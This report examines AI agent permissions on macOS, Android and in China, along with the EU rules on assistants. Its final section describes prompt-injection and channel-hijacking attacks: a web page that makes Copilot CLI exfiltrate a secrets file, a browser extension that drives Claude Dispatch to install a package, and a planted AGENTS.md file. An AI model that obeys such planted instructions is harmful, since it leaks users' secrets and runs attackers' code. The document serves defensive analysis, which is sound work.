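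Apple has made a similar change to the permission for operating other apps. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) quotes a report that macOS 27.2 had a single switch for it, called "Device Control and Data Access". An app with that access could send email, monitor the keyboard and control any other app. In 27.3, Apple reserves the accessibility permission for assistive technology and adds a new one for other software, called System & App Protection Override. A user can now let an agent control Mail but not Messages, and choose for each app whether the agent must ask first.

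These choices bring the Mac closer to least privilege, but several gaps remain:

- **Old permissions stay in force.** Someone who gave Muse Full Disk Access in September without understanding it won't see the new warning. To limit the app to certain folders, that person has to remove it from the list and add it again.
- **Users can't grant read-only access.** Tsai would like this option both as a user and as a developer. Without it, an agent that only needs to search a folder can also delete what is in it.
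- **In the November version, apps couldn't request particular folders.** They also couldn't find out which ones the user had allowed. Apple's advice to users who were unsure was to contact the developer.

Apple may already have closed part of the third gap. *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026) reports that a new feature, Private Folders, lets an app request access to specific sensitive folders instead of the whole disk.

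### Experts, small utilities and the warning that never goes away

Gruber was largely satisfied. The old alerts looked banal, and Gruber thinks the dialog for an exceptional permission should jar people into attention. Expert users have to click more, which Gruber considers an unavoidable trade-off.

Developers of small utilities were less happy. Tsai's *System & App Protection Override* (2026) quotes the developer of Maccy, an open-source clipboard manager. Maccy needs control of other apps only to press the paste shortcut for the user, because macOS gives apps no direct way to paste, but its developer has to request the whole permission. Another developer, Wojciech Kulik, counted nine clicks to grant it and called parts of the dialog false. Kulik also objected more broadly that "fear isn’t the same as understanding."

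That objection seems right for Maccy. The dialog describes the most an app could do with the permission, so a user can't tell from it that Maccy needs the permission to press two keys. If harmless utilities trigger the same red buttons as an agent that reads all the user's mail, permission fatigue is likely. Heer made the same point about Unclack, a tiny app that has to monitor the keyboard so it can mute the microphone while its user types.

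Apple's new menu bar indicator appears when apps use the override permission. Gruber, who runs several such utilities, had it on screen constantly with a count of ten. In *MacOS 27.3’s Live Activity Indicator for ‘System & App Protection Override’* (2026), he objects: "If everything gets a warning, nothing gets a warning." Apple has since added a switch that silences the indicator for individual apps. But if any other app triggers it, the count still includes the silenced apps, and the menu doesn't show which app triggered it. The expanded menu is more useful because it shows which privileged features each app has used and when.

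### Siri doesn't have to ask

Siri can reach much of the same data without any of these steps. Viticci (2026) writes in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* that Apple's assistant has comparable capabilities but doesn't go through the permission dialogs or appear in the Full Disk Access list. According to Heer, macOS 27 users have to exclude any app they don't want Siri to access. Muse and Claude, by contrast, get no access until the user agrees.

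Heer doesn't believe Apple is tightening the permission to protect Siri, but expects it to have much the same effect. Outside assistants already struggle to compete with one built into the system, and each added obstacle makes competing harder. Heer blames the lack of competition for Siri being "awful for a decade".

Heer also questions Apple's concern for the other people in a conversation. By default, iCloud device backups include the user's message history in a form that Apple can decrypt. Someone who turns on stronger encryption can't be sure that their friends have too.

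Viticci thinks the new controls could help Apple's rivals. People who don't trust Meta or OpenAI with a whole disk may be willing to give an agent one folder, especially when macOS enforces the limit. The controls would help only if these companies build agents that still work with partial access. Muse, for example, would have to work for a user who allows access only to a documents folder.

### Europe's order to Google

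European Union regulators have decided that a platform's own assistant should not keep this kind of advantage, at least on Android. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates large platforms it calls gatekeepers, requires Google to give competing services the same access to Android features as its own services have. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission adopted a binding decision on what this means for AI assistants. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features, many of them almost exclusive to Google's assistant, Gemini.

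| Purpose | Features Google must open | May Google require certification? |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Starting the assistant | Long press on the home button; a spoken wake word | No |
| Knowing the user's situation | App data stored on the phone; suggestions based on context; live microphone, camera, screen and speaker data | Yes, except for the live data |
| Acting | Tasks that apps offer to assistants; operating apps through the screen; changing system settings | Yes |
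| Computing resources | Models already on the phone; the assistant's own models; running in the background | No |

The user must consent to an assistant's access. For stored app data, the app's developer must also have agreed to share it, so a messaging company could withhold its users' stored conversations. Full Disk Access on a Mac gives messaging companies no such choice. Even if a company withholds stored conversations, an assistant with access to live screen data could read a conversation while it is on display.

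Google must open most of the features in Android 18, and no later than August 1, 2027. It has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

Google objected, warning that deep, system-level permissions for outside apps would bypass hardware safeguards and risk a security catastrophe, according to *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026). Digital Policy Alert reports that Alphabet and Google Ireland asked the EU's General Court on September 28 to annul all or part of the decision, which it lists as in force.

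The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says the measures include robust safeguards for privacy and security. The think tank Bruegel's working paper *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026) had judged the April draft "substantive and well-targeted". The final version gave Google more control than that draft, mainly by adding certification. Google and independent bodies may check that an assistant meets privacy, security and integrity standards before it gets access to the five restricted features.

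Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, finds this hard to reconcile with the Commission's earlier decision on Apple's iOS. In that decision, the Commission read the law's security exception narrowly, as covering the integrity of the system but not data protection or cybersecurity in general. It also rejected the argument that outsiders can't be trusted simply because they aren't the gatekeeper. The analysis suggests that the Commission may consider AI agents riskier than the connected devices in the Apple case.

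Gruber writes that the EU wants to use the DMA to make Apple open mail and messages on the iPhone. The Commission's July decision doesn't do that, since it binds only Google and covers neither iPhones nor Macs. It does forbid Google to burden rival assistants with "unnecessarily cumbersome settings" or extra friction, whereas Apple's new Mac dialogs work by adding friction that Siri users don't face.

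### Does a warning help against text that arrives later?

Suppose a freelancer lets an AI agent search the whole disk for receipts, after reading and understanding each red button. The decision is reasonable, because the agent comes from an honest company and the task calls for wide access. Two months later, an attacker uses a client's hacked account to send the freelancer an email with instructions to collect private messages and send them to a stranger. The agent reads the email while looking for receipts. macOS shows no new Full Disk Access dialog, because the permission hasn't changed.

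The warning was accurate, but it came two months too early to help with this decision. Apple tells users to bypass the protections only if they are certain that an app "is from a trustworthy source" and needs the access. That is good advice against dishonest developers, but it does much less against prompt injection, which can also work through an honest developer's app. The same applies to Siri, because a language model from a trusted company can still follow planted instructions.

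A stronger warning can still reduce the damage by persuading some people to refuse full access or allow only certain folders. If the freelancer had allowed only the folder with the receipts, macOS would have blocked the agent from opening the message files, whatever instructions the email contained. The agent could still have sent the receipts to someone else or deleted them. If it also had permission to control Messages, it could have read the conversations through the app.

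The option to make an agent ask before it controls an app comes closer to addressing the problem, because the request can appear after the planted text has arrived. A freelancer who asked the agent for receipts might wonder why it needs access to Messages. But a request to use Mail would look normal, and the attacker could use that approval too. People who run agents unattended are also likely to turn the requests off. The developer Peter Steinberger had wanted fewer alerts so that agents could work "without constant babysitting", and complained that Apple had added frightening ones.

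Europe's certification scheme puts the burden on the assistant's developer instead of the user. Google may require an assistant to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which could include resistance to planted instructions. Wolters Kluwer points out that this requirement isn't testable as written, and Google, which competes with the applicants, has to make it testable. Google's draft terms are due by February 1, 2027, and the final terms by May 1.

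## Phone assistants that operate other apps on Android

The Digital Markets Act will require Google to let rival assistants in Europe operate Android apps through the screen, but some assistants already operate other companies' apps. They use the accessibility permission, system-level rights from the phone's maker, or interfaces that the apps provide for this purpose. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, began using system-level rights for its assistant in December 2025. By October 2026, the developers of 151 apps had refused to let the assistant operate them.

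### Three ways into another app

Android keeps each app in its own sandbox, so an assistant can't open another app's stored data. It can only use what the other app displays or shares.

A user can grant the accessibility permission to an ordinary downloaded app. According to Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps that misuse accessibility*, an app with this permission can view the screen, observe the user's actions and perform gestures. 杨 (2026), in *授权分野、制度围栏，AI手机走到十字路口*, reports that Honor and other Chinese phone makers used this permission for early assistants, which tapped through apps as a person would.

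System-level rights give an assistant similar powers, but the user can't grant them to a downloaded app. The phone's maker has to treat the assistant as part of the operating system.

An interface lets the assistant operate another app without seeing the screen. The app's developer publishes a list of functions, such as booking a ride, and the assistant calls one with the details filled in. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) reports that the Chinese map app Gaode and the office app Feishu support a common standard for such interfaces, while the delivery company Meituan does not.

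| Route | What the assistant sees | What it can press | What the other app can refuse |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Accessibility permission | Most of what any app shows on the screen | Nearly anything the user could press | It can shield marked content on newer Android versions, or stop working until the user turns the permission off |
| System-level rights | The screen, whichever app is open | Nearly anything, through simulated touches | Nothing by default, though it can try to detect the assistant and block it |
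| Interface | Only the data the app returns | Nothing on the screen; it calls functions instead | Any function, by not offering it |

央视新闻's *AI手机一句话办事 为何被各大应用说“不”？* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, explains why companies don't all use interfaces. Reading the screen works in almost any app, but it conflicts with the apps' security checks and business interests. Interfaces make clear who may do what and who is responsible, but each one takes a long negotiation.

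### Why one accessibility grant reaches so far

An Android app with the accessibility permission can read a one-time code that a bank texts to its customer when the code appears on the screen, in a notification or in the conversation. It can do this even though Android's sandbox keeps it out of the messaging app's storage. It also doesn't need access to text messages, which Google lets apps in its Play store request only if the user has made them the default app for texts or the default assistant.

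An assistant app that can read login codes sent by text message may also be able to press buttons in the banking app. The code is supposed to prove that the person logging in also holds the phone, but it proves very little if one program can both request and read it. Google's store rules forbid developers to obtain text-message data except through the text-message permissions, but a dishonest developer can break those rules.

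Copied text has the same problem despite Android's limits on clipboard reading, because most of it is visible on the screen before the user copies it and after they paste it.

Sacks describes a study in which the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a Chinese think tank, examined six phones with AI agents. The assistants used accessibility access to read private screen content and act without notifying the user. They could see bank card passwords and chat logs. Some phones turned the access off when the task ended, which comes close to a permission limited to one task. Others turned it on to hail a taxi and left it on.

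heise's *Android 17* mentions an optional flag, available since Android 16, that developers can use to protect sensitive data in their apps. It can help only in apps that use it. Banks also ask customers to restrict access themselves, and Standard Chartered tells owners of Honor phones how to turn off the accessibility permission for apps that may be risky.

### The Doubao phone

On December 1, 2025, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE launched the Nubia M153, a prototype with ByteDance's Doubao assistant preinstalled. Caixin's *In Depth* (2025) describes an official video in which the assistant compared prices across shopping apps and booked restaurant tables. The assistant operated both ByteDance's apps and those of its rivals.

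ZTE had given the assistant permission to inject input events, which phone makers typically reserve for their own system components. Industry experts cited in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) said the assistant could use this permission to read the screen and simulate the user's touches. ByteDance's Doubao team confirmed that the permission was system-level, but denied hacking anything and said the assistant used it only with the user's explicit consent. It also said that the assistant would not make payments or prove the user's identity, and that ByteDance neither stored screen content in the cloud nor trained models on it.

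According to Sacks, the phone still uploads a picture of the screen at each step of a task that requires planning, and ByteDance's servers process it without keeping it. Sacks also describes a viral video, since removed, in which a user's bank balance appeared on other devices logged in to Doubao. The video doesn't show whether ByteDance kept the data, but it explains why users doubted the assurances.

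The other apps reacted within days:

- **WeChat**, Tencent's messaging and payment app, logged users out with a message about an abnormal login environment. It told Li and colleagues that it had taken no deliberate action and that its security controls may have been triggered.
- **Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank** displayed warnings in their apps that told customers to disable the assistant before continuing.
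- **Taobao and Alipay**, Alibaba's shopping site and its payment affiliate, blocked the phone, according to Sacks.

China Daily (2025) reports that apps also froze some users' accounts. The banks were concerned that they couldn't distinguish the assistant's taps from the customer's. A fraud check that looks for unusual behaviour is much less useful if a program also makes the normal taps. The apps could evidently detect the assistant, but they could only block it or accept everything it did.

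ByteDance backed down on December 5, restricting the assistant's use for collecting points and rewards in apps, further limiting it in banking, payment and other financial apps, and suspending it in some competitive games. According to a machine-written summary that Caixin publishes with its report, ByteDance had already stopped the assistant from operating WeChat.

### A public list of refusals

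ByteDance tried again in September 2026 with a consumer version of the assistant on a new phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra. TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026) says the assistant can also search the phone's photos, messages and notes. It controls other apps "through simulated taps and supported tools", according to *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus in China’s smartphone* (Ma, 2026).

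ByteDance published the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), which lets developers declare what its Doubao phone assistant may do in their apps. 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026) explains that a developer can forbid all automation or restrict particular actions, such as taking screenshots, simulating input or changing content. For the first 30 days, the assistant operated only the phone's built-in apps, ByteDance's apps and those whose developers had agreed. After that, ByteDance would gradually extend it to other apps unless their developers refused.

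The new rules made the first phone less useful. *China Entrepreneur* magazine's *豆包手机，先踩了一脚刹车* (2026) reports that from September 14, M153 owners could no longer use the assistant to hail taxis or order food. When a reporter for *National Business Daily* (2026) tried WeChat, Meituan, Taobao and the social app Xiaohongshu on the NaviX Ultra's first day on sale, the assistant could open all four apps but could not carry out tasks in any of them.

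The list of refusals came out in October. According to Yicai's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026), 65 of the 151 apps belonged to Tencent's group, 23 to Alibaba's, 14 to the short-video company Kuaishou and 11 to Meituan. Those four groups account for three-quarters of the refusals, and all of them compete with ByteDance in some business. The AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi also refused. A commercial motive is therefore plausible, but the list doesn't include reasons, and it also contains two large banks and the three biggest telecom operators, which have more obvious security concerns.

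CCTV News compares SAEP with the Robots protocol, which websites use to tell search engines what they may collect. Zheng Senwen, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the broadcaster that SAEP could help apps stop treating user-authorised assistants as malicious cheating tools, and that it would let companies settle conflicts before they break out. But Zheng said that turning one company's initiative into a standard would require the rest of the industry to take part and regulators to provide guidance.

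SAEP works only if ByteDance's assistant follows the list, just as a website's Robots file works only if search engines choose to follow it. If the assistant does, a planted instruction shouldn't be able to make Doubao send money through Alipay. Malware could ignore the list, but it would still have to get past Alipay's own checks.

杨 points out that if developers must opt in, developers of small apps may never do the work, leaving only the largest apps available to assistants. An opt-out system includes more apps, but it obliges thousands of developers to respond to a company they may have no dealings with. ByteDance's rules began as opt-in and became opt-out after 30 days.

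### Whose consent an assistant needs

Chinese authorities have moved towards requiring the app's consent as well as the user's, known as "dual authorization". On the day the M153 launched, the Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee issued guidelines that call for dual authorization and oppose agents that bypass an app's verification by imitating its user. 杨 adds that the agent should identify itself and work through standard interfaces. The committee acknowledged that building such a system would take time.

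The early regulatory response to the phone itself is less clear. Media reports in December 2025 claimed that regulators had summoned ByteDance executives, but TechNode's *ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone* (2025) quotes a source familiar with the matter who called this untrue. Industry contacts told Sacks that regulators were watching how people used the phone before deciding whether to intervene.

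According to 杨, the Guangzhou Internet Court issued an interim order on April 30, 2026, in the first Chinese unfair-competition case about AI agents. 杨 interprets the order as judicial support for dual authorization. In May, three government departments published policy on the use of agents. In August, China's payment industry association introduced a pledge on agent security, and work on a mandatory national standard began at about the same time. In November, 人民网's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体，要“持证上岗”了* (2026) reported that agents preinstalled on phones would need to be certified.

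The NaviX Ultra had already received a network licence from the industry ministry on September 1 (宁, 2026, *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？*). The licence didn't require any app to let in the phone's assistant.

Several legal scholars oppose dual authorization, which requires an agent to have permission from both the user and the app. 第一财经's *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book a window seat on a flight. Under the rule, the agent needs the airline app's permission to press a search button that the user can press without it. The article argues that Chinese statutes make the individual's consent decisive, and that requiring thousands of separate approvals would let companies decide whether their competitors may enter the market.

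It also cites a US case in which Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser agent shops on Amazon for its users, and won a preliminary injunction. In August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted the injunction, reasoning that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon.

The argument for requiring the app's permission is about responsibility. 央视新闻 notes that if malware takes over an authorised assistant and empties an account, nobody has settled whether the user, the assistant's developer or the app should bear the loss. 第一财经 accepts some of the concerns, including that one general authorisation may not match the specific tasks an agent later performs. Chinese law also forbids companies to obtain data by bypassing technical protections, so an assistant that evades an app's block could be unlawful even if the user's consent is otherwise enough.

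Experts at a seminar covered by 宁 broadly agreed that an assistant shouldn't need the app's approval for everyday errands, but that payments and other sensitive actions justify an extra check. This division seems sensible, and it puts the check close to the harmful action, so it can still come after the assistant has read a planted instruction.

### Gemini works in its own window

On February 25, 2026, Google announced a test feature that lets its Gemini assistant operate other apps. The first phones to get it were the Pixel 10 series and Samsung's Galaxy S26, in the United States and South Korea. Android Central's *Google just gave Gemini the power to control apps on the Galaxy* (2026) lists the first apps supported in the United States as Lyft, Uber, Grubhub, DoorDash, Uber Eats and Starbucks, with Instacart to follow; none is a banking or messaging app.

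Gemini also reads and taps the screen, but it runs the chosen app in a "secure, virtual window", according to Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026). The user can keep using the phone, watch the task or take over. Google says Gemini can access only a limited set of apps this way, not the rest of the device. 9to5Google's *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place orders* reports that Google processes the virtual screen in the cloud, so some of the data leaves the phone, as with Doubao.

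Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes several points at which the user decides:

| Moment | What the user does |
| :- | :- |
| Before screen automation runs | Chooses "Always allow", "Ask every time" or "Do not allow" |
| Before the task, if needed | Reviews Gemini's plan |
| Before a message or a change of delivery address | Confirms the action |
| At a password, payment detail, sign-in or new account | Takes control and completes the step |
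| At the end | Books the ride or places the order |

Google says only that Gemini "aims to" ask for the confirmations and "may" hand over control, and it warns that a planted instruction could lead Gemini to place an order without asking. If a restaurant's page contained such an instruction, the attacker might have the user's order sent to the wrong address or send messages through the app's chat. But if the window works as described, Gemini could not then read a one-time code in the messaging app. Doubao's system-level right covered the whole screen, so the damage there depended much more on how the assistant itself behaved.

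Gemini can still use Connected Apps after a user selects "Do not allow," as they have separate settings. Connected Apps is Google's name for apps that Gemini reaches through an interface. Gemini uses such an interface first when it can.

### Google's limits on everyone else

Google has barred most rival agents in its store from using Android's accessibility permission. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* prohibits an app from using the permission to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". It still allows automation that follows a fixed script written by a person. Google's *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information* (2025), a preview of the wording that took effect on January 28, 2026, explains that autonomous agents could change settings, get around privacy controls or act without the user's knowledge.

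These are fair objections, and they apply to any agent that can be misled. But Google's assistant can operate apps through the virtual window, while a competitor without a phone maker as a partner has to persuade each app's developer to offer an interface. Google Play's rules also have little effect in China, where the store isn't available.

Android 17, released in 2026, blocks accessibility access for every app that isn't labelled as an accessibility tool when the user turns on Advanced Protection, a mode with stricter security settings. Android also revokes the permission from any such app that already has it. Android Authority tested the block in a preview version with dynamicSpot, an app that displays floating pop-ups, and could not grant it the permission. Help Net Security's *What's new in Android 17?* lists the change among the features of the finished release.

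Google can't remove the permission for everyone because disabled people depend on it. A blind person's screen reader has to read every app, including the bank's, and someone who can't use a touchscreen may need software that can press every button. Google therefore exempts tools whose main purpose is to support people with disabilities, and lets them use the permission even if they act autonomously.

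A general voice assistant doesn't qualify, even if it would help some people with motor impairments. Google's exclusion is understandable, because almost any developer could claim that their assistant helps somebody. But a disabled user may find a mainstream AI agent more useful than a specialised tool, and 第一财经 lists helping disabled people with complicated interfaces as an ordinary use of agents.

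Small developers are also at a disadvantage. Launchers, automation tools and customisation apps have long used the permission to do things that Android allows no other way. heise also cites the password manager Bitwarden, which uses it to find the fields it should fill in. Developers of such apps can't get system-level rights as ByteDance did from ZTE, and few have enough influence to negotiate with every app they work with. Android's Advanced Protection mode doesn't let users make an exception for a single app they trust, so they have to give up either the app or the stricter security of the whole mode.

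## Agents that run with the user's own rights: GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Desktop

A coding agent on a laptop runs with the rights of the user who starts it, so it usually faces no barrier like the sandbox that separates an Android assistant from other apps. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) points out that a programmer's rights often cover the keys for putting new code on a live website, which sit in the same folders as the code.

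### What holds the agent back

GitHub Copilot CLI is a command-line coding agent. According to GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*, it searches files, reads them and runs read-only commands without asking. It asks before it edits a file, opens a web address or runs a command that could change something. The user can approve the action once or for the rest of the session.

Copilot CLI guards writing more closely than reading, whereas clipboard rules usually do the reverse. This suits GitHub's stated aim of avoiding unintended changes, but it protects secrets less well. The contents of a password file may already be in the model's context before the agent first requests the user's approval. After that, the only protection left is the user's decision when the agent requests approval to send something out.

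A user can permanently approve a tool for one project folder, but permanently approving a web address covers its whole domain in every later session. The approval includes pages by strangers if many people can publish on that domain.

Users can also list allowed and denied actions in advance. In one of GitHub's examples, the agent may use every function of the version-control program Git except the one that publishes code. A denied tool stays denied even if the user has allowed everything else. Users can also hide a tool, such as web search, from the model. Lists work well when the entries are narrow, but an entry that allows all commands allows nearly everything. GitHub points out that a command can install packages, delete files or make network requests, just as the user can.

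Copilot CLI also has an autopilot mode, in which it goes from one step to the next without waiting for the user. Autopilot and the permission settings are separate choices, and the combination determines what happens to a request that the user hasn't already allowed:

| Setting | Who judges the request | What happens |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Manual approval | The user | Copilot waits for an answer |
| Assisted permissions | An AI model, then the user if needed | Requests that the model considers clearly safe go ahead; the user decides the rest |
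| Autopilot with limited permissions | Nobody | Copilot denies the request and may be unable to finish the task |
| All permissions, with or without autopilot | Nobody | The request goes ahead |

GitHub made assisted permissions generally available on October 26, 2026. Users no longer have to click to approve every routine test or file, which should reduce permission fatigue. But Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Copilot lets AI approve its own terminal commands* that GitHub has not published the rules the model uses to judge requests or how often people overrule it. Rojas cites a developer newsletter that advises treating the mode as "a probability, not a policy" for this reason.

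Company administrators can forbid full permissions and still allow the assisted mode. In unattended runs, the assisted mode replaces blanket approval of tools. If Copilot can't turn on the assisted mode, it writes a warning that nobody may be there to read, then continues, presumably with the blanket approval still in force.

A sandbox limits what the agent can do without relying on anyone's judgment during the task. GitHub suggests using one, on the computer or in the cloud, before granting wide permissions. It strongly recommends granting full permissions only in an isolated environment, and tells users never to start Copilot CLI with them by default.

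GitHub treats its cloud agent more strictly. It runs in a temporary environment that GitHub destroys after the session, and a firewall blocks connections to unauthorised servers by default. For the user's own machine, GitHub's *Application card* describes permission prompts as "a key safety mechanism" and all of Copilot CLI's actions as limited to the current folder and subject to explicit prompts. This is a fair description of the cautious settings, but not of a session with full permissions. GitHub warns elsewhere that with automatic approval of all tools, Copilot has the same access as the user to files on the computer.

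Moving an agent to the cloud doesn't necessarily remove the problem. OpenAI's Codex Cloud runs on OpenAI's servers, but companies can connect it to their private networks through Tailscale, a tool for linking machines securely. Heaton quotes Tailscale's warning that by default Codex "could reach nearly everything" on such a network. Tailscale advises giving the agent a separate identity with its own rules, so it doesn't inherit the access of the employee who created its key.

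### A web page, a secrets file and 28 seconds

In October 2026 the security company Adversa AI published a test in which Copilot CLI leaked a developer's secrets. The researchers put the agent in autopilot mode and asked it to read a single web page. The page contained hidden instructions, which the agent treated as its own plan. It opened the kind of file where many projects keep production passwords and keys, and sent the contents to a server standing in for the attacker's. According to Heaton, the contents arrived 28 seconds later, and nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the machine.

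The agent could open the file because the developer could, and it could send the contents because nobody had to approve the connection, so it didn't have to break any protection. Under GitHub's rules, an agent in autopilot with limited permissions would have refused any step that needed approval, so the agent in the test must have had full permissions or earlier approvals that covered the same steps.

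The result depended on the model. One model carried out the attack in 50% of attempts, while two others refused it. Copilot CLI has an Auto setting that chooses the model, and Adversa points out that the user "does not choose, and does not see" which one handles the session. Two developers with identical settings could therefore read the same page on the same day, and only one might lose a password file.

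Heaton advises choosing a model by hand, which makes the agent's behaviour easier to predict. But the two refusals are evidence about only one attack. An attacker who knew which model a developer used could keep rewriting the page until the attack worked, and the developer would have no reason to suspect anything before then.

Adversa AI sells software that monitors coding agents and stops dangerous actions, so it has a commercial interest in showing that built-in protections are too weak. That is a reason to be careful with its general conclusions, but less of a reason to doubt the leak itself, since GitHub disputed only how to classify it.

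### Did the user choose the risk?

GitHub declined to treat the test as a vulnerability. According to Heaton, the company told The Register, a technology news site, that the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content.

GitHub may well be right if a vulnerability is defined narrowly as a way around a limit that the product promised to enforce, because the user had removed the limit. Somebody had to switch on autopilot, allow the agent to act without asking and leave production passwords within its reach, and GitHub warns about broad permissions in several places. There is also no single mistake in the program that a patch could correct, because any language model may follow text that it was only supposed to read.

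But a user who asks an agent to read a page hasn't agreed to send passwords to a stranger. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, about the Copilot extension for the VS Code editor, warns that planted instructions can expose access tokens and confidential files, or even run code "without the user’s explicit consent".

GitHub also influenced the choice. In April 2026, a user who entered autopilot without having granted every permission saw three options, with "Enable all permissions" marked as recommended. GitHub's guide said Copilot works best that way. It warned that the agent could then alter and delete files, but not that files might leave the computer. Another page of GitHub's documentation strongly advised against taking the recommended option on an ordinary laptop. Unless GitHub changed the prompt before October, it is hard to hold the user solely responsible for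 the choice.

GitHub itself limits this risk in its cloud agent, where a firewall is on by default to keep code and data from leaving by accident or through an attack. According to GitHub, the agent also reads comments on a reported issue only if their writers are allowed to change the project, so a stranger's comment on a public project shouldn't reach the model.

GitHub's answer is fair to a user who read and understood the warnings before continuing, but much less fair to one who pressed the button marked "recommended" and asked the agent to read a page of documentation. GitHub could help the second user without conceding that the test showed a vulnerability, for example by having the prompt that grants full permissions also start a sandbox.

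### Claude Dispatch: from a browser extension to the desktop

Claude Dispatch lets users send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app for computers, where an agent can open local files and run commands. *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman's report for the company Forever Security (November 4, 2026), describes how a browser extension could use Dispatch to run code on the user's computer.

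Dispatch accepted instructions from any signed-in session on the Claude website. Many browser extensions can read and operate the sites their user visits. An extension with that permission for Claude's site could send the desktop agent messages that appeared to come from the user. It could do this without exploiting a browser flaw or exceeding its browser permissions.

In the demonstration, Weizman sent four prewritten prompts and automated the clicks on the website's approval buttons. Claude hesitated to install an unfamiliar software package but went ahead after a reassuring follow-up message, also written in the user's voice. The package opened the Calculator app, a common and harmless way for researchers to prove that they can run a program on someone's machine.

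The extension may be on a different computer from the one that runs the program, because Dispatch connects devices signed in to the same account. An extension in a browser at home could send commands to a laptop at work. In Weizman's example, an employee signs in to a personal Claude account on a company computer. The employer may check every extension on that computer and still not know about the one on the employee's home PC.

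Forever Security reported the flaw to Anthropic on May 14, 2026. According to Weizman, Anthropic accepted the report as valid and said it aimed to retire Dispatch by the end of October. Weizman wrote that the flaw would remain exploitable until then. The November post still describes the retirement as under way, so it is unclear whether Anthropic met the date. Either way, Anthropic knew about the flaw for more than five months while users were exposed to it, and most of them had no way to know.

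Weizman argues that removing Dispatch won't settle the matter. Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions also let a website direct an agent on the user's machine, and Weizman says extensions can carry out "the very same attack" through them. The objection to the design is that a signed-in web session doesn't prove that the user authorised a command. This seems right as a principle. Whether the attack works equally well through the other two features is less well supported, because the demonstration with the four prompts concerned Dispatch, and Weizman has left the wider implications to a later post. (Forever Security, like Adversa, sells protection to companies, and Weizman's advice that they should govern extensions and AI agents matches its business.)

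### Persuading an agent and giving it orders

Copilot CLI received a request from its user and then followed instructions in a page, whereas Claude Desktop received the attacker's request through a channel meant for the user. The extension had to persuade Claude to comply, but its messages appeared to come from the user, whose instructions Claude is supposed to follow. In this respect the attack resembles the flaw Patrick Wardle found in Meta's Muse, which let an attacker add orders to the user's dictation.

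This difference affects which fix would work. Training a model to distrust web pages might have protected the password file but, as with Muse, does little against an instruction that appears to come from the user. A model suspicious enough to resist such instructions would also refuse many real requests, since people do ask their agents to install unfamiliar packages. Dispatch had to be fixed in the channel, which let a web page with few privileges, in a browser full of extensions, give instructions to an agent with broad access to the machine.

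Instruction files fall somewhere between the two. Coding agents look for them in the folder where they start, because programmers use these files to explain how a project works. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes an instruction file that Forever Security found in a customer's Downloads folder and announced on October 22. The file contained instructions for AI coding agents to install a package already known to be malicious. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran. It couldn't work out how the file had got there.

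In the company's own tests, similar files took control of both OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code. The agent treats the file's text almost like the user's own instructions, although almost any website can get a file into Downloads if the user clicks on the wrong thing. David advises never starting an agent in that folder or any other that the user doesn't control. This case is stronger evidence of an actual attack than either demonstration because the file was on a real customer's computer, even though nobody has identified an attacker.

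Researchers found other ways into Claude's tools in 2026. Mozilla's 0DIN team showed that Claude Code could be at risk from a software project whose files look clean. According to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026), the dangers included stolen credentials and a connection that gives an outsider a command line on the developer's machine. Researchers also used a single browser extension to hijack the AI features of five products, including Claude. Both that attack and Weizman's start with an extension that the user installed for some other reason.

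Ordinary malware has also begun to use coding agents. Heaton cites a report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, on a worm that infected more than 400 packages in npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The worm steals cloud keys and, without having to manipulate a model, changes settings so that it runs again whenever the developer opens a project or starts an AI coding session.

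### Which brake would have worked?

A prompt before each action could have stopped the Copilot leak, because a developer who had asked the agent to read one page would have had good reason to question why it was trying to contact a different server. Dispatch did ask for approval, but the extension clicked "Allow" itself, since the buttons were on the website it controlled. The prompt would have had to appear where the extension couldn't reach it, such as on the desktop. That would be awkward for a feature whose users are often away from their desks. A confirmation in the phone app might be a workable compromise, as long as the extension couldn't reach that too.

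Lists would have helped Copilot's user more than Claude's. If the developer had allowed access only to the page's address and denied other ways of reaching the network, the agent would have had nowhere to send the file. A ban on installing packages would have blocked the method Weizman used, but the extension could have prompted Claude to do something else on the list, such as reading private documents and showing them in the chat.

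It is harder to predict what an automatic reviewer would have done. A model that checks each request might well have noticed a password file being sent to an unknown server, but Copilot's assisted permissions became generally available about three weeks after the reports of Adversa's test. GitHub hasn't published enough to estimate how often such a model would catch this. With Dispatch, a reviewer that compared the agent's actions with the user's instructions would have found that they matched, because the attacker had written the instructions.

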